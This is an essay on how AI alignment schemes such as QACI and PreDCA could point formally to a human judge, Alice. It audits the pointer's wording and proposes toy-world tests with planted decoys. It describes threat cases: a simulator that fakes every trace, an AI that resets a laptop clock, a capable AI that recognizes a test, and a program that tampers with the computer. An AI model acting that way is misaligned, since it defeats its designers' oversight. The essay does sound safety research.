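Requiring a candidate to pass several tests keeps out more strangers, but it also rejects the right person more often. In an invented example, the designers combine a file test, a precursor test and a test of causal closeness. Each test wrongly rejects Alice 10% of the time and wrongly accepts a stranger 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. One stranger in 1,000 passes all three tests, but Alice passes all three only 73% of the time.

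The tests' errors won't be independent for the most dangerous candidates. A complete simulation of Alice's office contains her file, her part in the AI's origin and her quick replies, so it passes all three tests. Combining tests therefore works much better against accidental matches than against someone who copies everything the tests measure.

### Auditing one pointer

Suppose the designers want to find their judge with the pointer "the person who wrote this file on this computer on this date". The file is a long letter, the computer is Alice's laptop and the date is 3 March.

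The acceptance test reveals a fault in the pointer before anyone lists a candidate. The test requires Alice as she was from 1 to 7 March, but the date in the pointer only specifies when she wrote the letter, so the AI could consult her in June, after she has lived with it for months. The pointer's wording also doesn't exclude threats, drugs or copies run by strangers.

Next, the designers take each word and ask what else could satisfy it. "Wrote" fits the person who chose the words, the person who typed them and perhaps the person who saved the file. "This file" could mean the copy on the laptop or any string with the same bits, including a backup on a server. "This computer" fits nobody if Alice wrote the letter on her phone and the laptop only downloaded it. "This date" depends on a clock, and a laptop set to another time zone might record 4 March. "Person" needs a formula too, and a loose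 formula might also fit an AI.

In the intended story, Alice composes and types the letter alone and of her own free will. The designers change one fact in this story at a time and check whom the pointer picks out. They then revise the wording twice:

- **First revision:** "the human being whose choices settled the wording of this file when this computer first stored it on 3 March".
- **Second revision:** "the one human being whose choices settled the wording of this file and who typed it when this computer first stored it on 3 March, as that person was from 1 to 7 March". The AI discards any hypothesis in which nobody fits, or more than one person does.

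| Fact changed | Original wording | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague typed what Alice dictated | Alice or the colleague | Alice | Nobody |
| The AI later saves the letter again and sets back the laptop's clock | Possibly the AI | Alice | Alice |
| A man dictated the letter to Alice under threat | Alice, under threat | The man | Nobody |
| Six colleagues agreed on the text and Alice typed it | Alice or the group | The group | Nobody |
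| Someone drugs Alice in June | Alice after the drug | Alice after the drug | Alice as she was in March |
| A simulator stages the whole week | The simulated Alice | The simulated Alice | The simulated Alice |

The first revision replaces "wrote" with a counterfactual test of whether the letter would have contained different words if this person had wanted them. This excludes the typist, who would have typed Alice's words whatever he thought of them. The phrase "first stored" excludes the AI's later copy.

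The revised test excludes a neighbor who did no harm, but it picks out the neighbor who made the threat. The letter would have been different if he had wanted different words, but not if Alice had. The AI therefore consults him instead of Alice, whom it at least consulted under the original wording, when it might have worked out that she was frightened.

The second revision excludes the man because he didn't type the letter, and the group because no single member decided the letter's wording. The added dates deal with the drug. But the revision also rejects the innocent case in which Alice dictates to a colleague, and simulators could exploit the rule for discarding hypotheses.

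As an illustration, suppose the AI gives 60% of the weight to the hypothesis that Alice wrote the letter alone, 30% to the hypothesis that a colleague typed it for her, and 10% to the hypothesis that a simulator staged the scene with Alice as the only person and faked every trace of anyone else. Under the first revision, the real Alice has 90% of the weight. The second revision discards the colleague hypothesis, so the real Alice has 60/70, or about 86%, and the simulated Alice has about 14%.

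Then the AI finds a door log showing that the colleague was there all day, which refutes the hypothesis that Alice was alone. Suppose the log is equally likely under the other two hypotheses, because the simulator would have faked it. Under the first revision, the real Alice still has 30/40, or 75%, of the weight. Under the second, the AI discards the true hypothesis, and the simulated Alice has all the remaining weight.

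The designers can't fix this by wording alone, but they can also control how the letter is typed. If Alice types it by herself in a locked room, with a camera running, exactly one person in the true hypothesis fits the description. So the audit also produces instructions for 3 March. These precautions don't rule out the simulator, since a simulation can include the locked room and the camera.

Another fact to vary is whether Alice knows what the letter is for. Christiano's 2011 list of hazards includes a person who realizes that others are specifying her from her behavior and changes it to influence the result. This does little harm here because the letter is used only to locate Alice. Even if she filled it with flattery or random digits, it would still lead back to her. In the brain-record scheme, however, the data are a sample of her behavior, so if she puts on an act for an hour, she could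 affect every answer the AI predicts.

Neither revision would work for the beneficiary. The second would have the AI care for Alice during a week that is already over. The designers could instead use the letter to find her and then track the same living woman from the AI's first day onward. That raises new questions, such as how the formula would tell her from a duplicate if somebody made one.

### What a small world could test

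Leake explains QACI's file search using a universe that is a Game of Life grid. The search looks for programs that take the state of the whole grid and return the right file as a string. Researchers could build on this by testing the formula in a small artificial world. They would know the world's complete history and who produced each file, so they could check every answer the formula gave.

Such an experiment could include one simple agent to play Alice and a decoy for each error: a region that runs a copy of the world, a neighbor who edits her file, an event that changes what she wants, a group that votes on what she writes, and an AI that can write files of its own. The researchers would add the decoys one at a time and then together. For each world, they would record whether the formula returned Alice, something else or nothing. They need all three counts because a formula that nearly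 always returns nothing makes few wrong identifications.

They could also vary how hard the AI searches. If the formula finds Alice among 100 candidates but a decoy among a million, the experiment would reproduce a danger of strong optimization in a case where the right answer is known.

Different schemes need different worlds:

- **Brain-record scheme:** record a simple creature in a deterministic world and see whether the shortest matching program describes the creature, one of its habits or the whole world.
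- **QACI:** plant copies of the question file before and after the real one, then check whether replacing a file changes anything it shouldn't.
- **PreDCA:** log the actions of several agents at one screen and calculate who is closest. This needs no simulated physics at all.
- **Assistance games:** halfway through a game, give the controls to a player who wants something else. Researchers could do this with the Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained.

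MetaEthical.AI would need a world with artificial brains whose norms the researchers had chosen. They could then supply the wrong brain on purpose and see whether the output revealed the mistake.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a formal pointer to a person against planted decoys. Leake said that the part of QACI that locates a file might be testable experimentally "to some extent". The closest result is still the impostor case that Shapira and colleagues reported.

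If an experiment on 1,000 random small worlds produced no errors, the true error rate for worlds of that kind would probably be below 0.3%. But that figure wouldn't cover a decoy nobody had thought of.

The length of the programs is a harder limit. There are about 2 million strings of up to 20 bits and about 2 trillion of up to 40, so trying every program quickly becomes impossible as the length grows. The invented examples of Alice used descriptions of 500 or 600 bits. To make the search feasible, researchers would have to design a programming language in which Alice and the decoys all had short descriptions, and their choice of language could determine whether the pointer identified Alice or a decoy.

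### What has to wait for a powerful AI

A successful toy experiment wouldn't show how much weight simulators have in the real universe, since that depends on description lengths nobody can measure. It also wouldn't show what a much more capable AI could forge. The designers could give each new version the same test, but the first version able to make a convincing Alice might also be able to recognize the test.

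QACI is especially hard to test in advance because its AI takes only one action. A commenter on Leake's dialogue objects that the scheme places so many constraints on the AI that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent for the scheme to work at all. The commenter would prefer a system with a "capabilities dial" that people could turn up gradually and no further than necessary. Designers could then check at each setting whether the AI's pointer picked out the person they meant.

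The AI will also have to approximate its formula, whereas researchers may be able to calculate the exact answer in a toy world. One reader asked Kosoy whether a shortcut for updating hypotheses could favor those with small errors about the human that make the AI pick the wrong action, even though its formula is right. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, and that this convergence would be a mathematical fact or at least a conjecture.

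A proof could cover attacks that no experiment included, which makes it more useful than testing against simulators. But it would need assumptions about the machine. A program that the AI runs while thinking might break into the computer and change the result, and a theorem about hypotheses doesn't prevent that. Kosoy hopes to build in the assumption that the vast majority of programs won't do this, without making the AI so cautious that it runs nothing. The more engineers do to secure the computer, the easier this should be.
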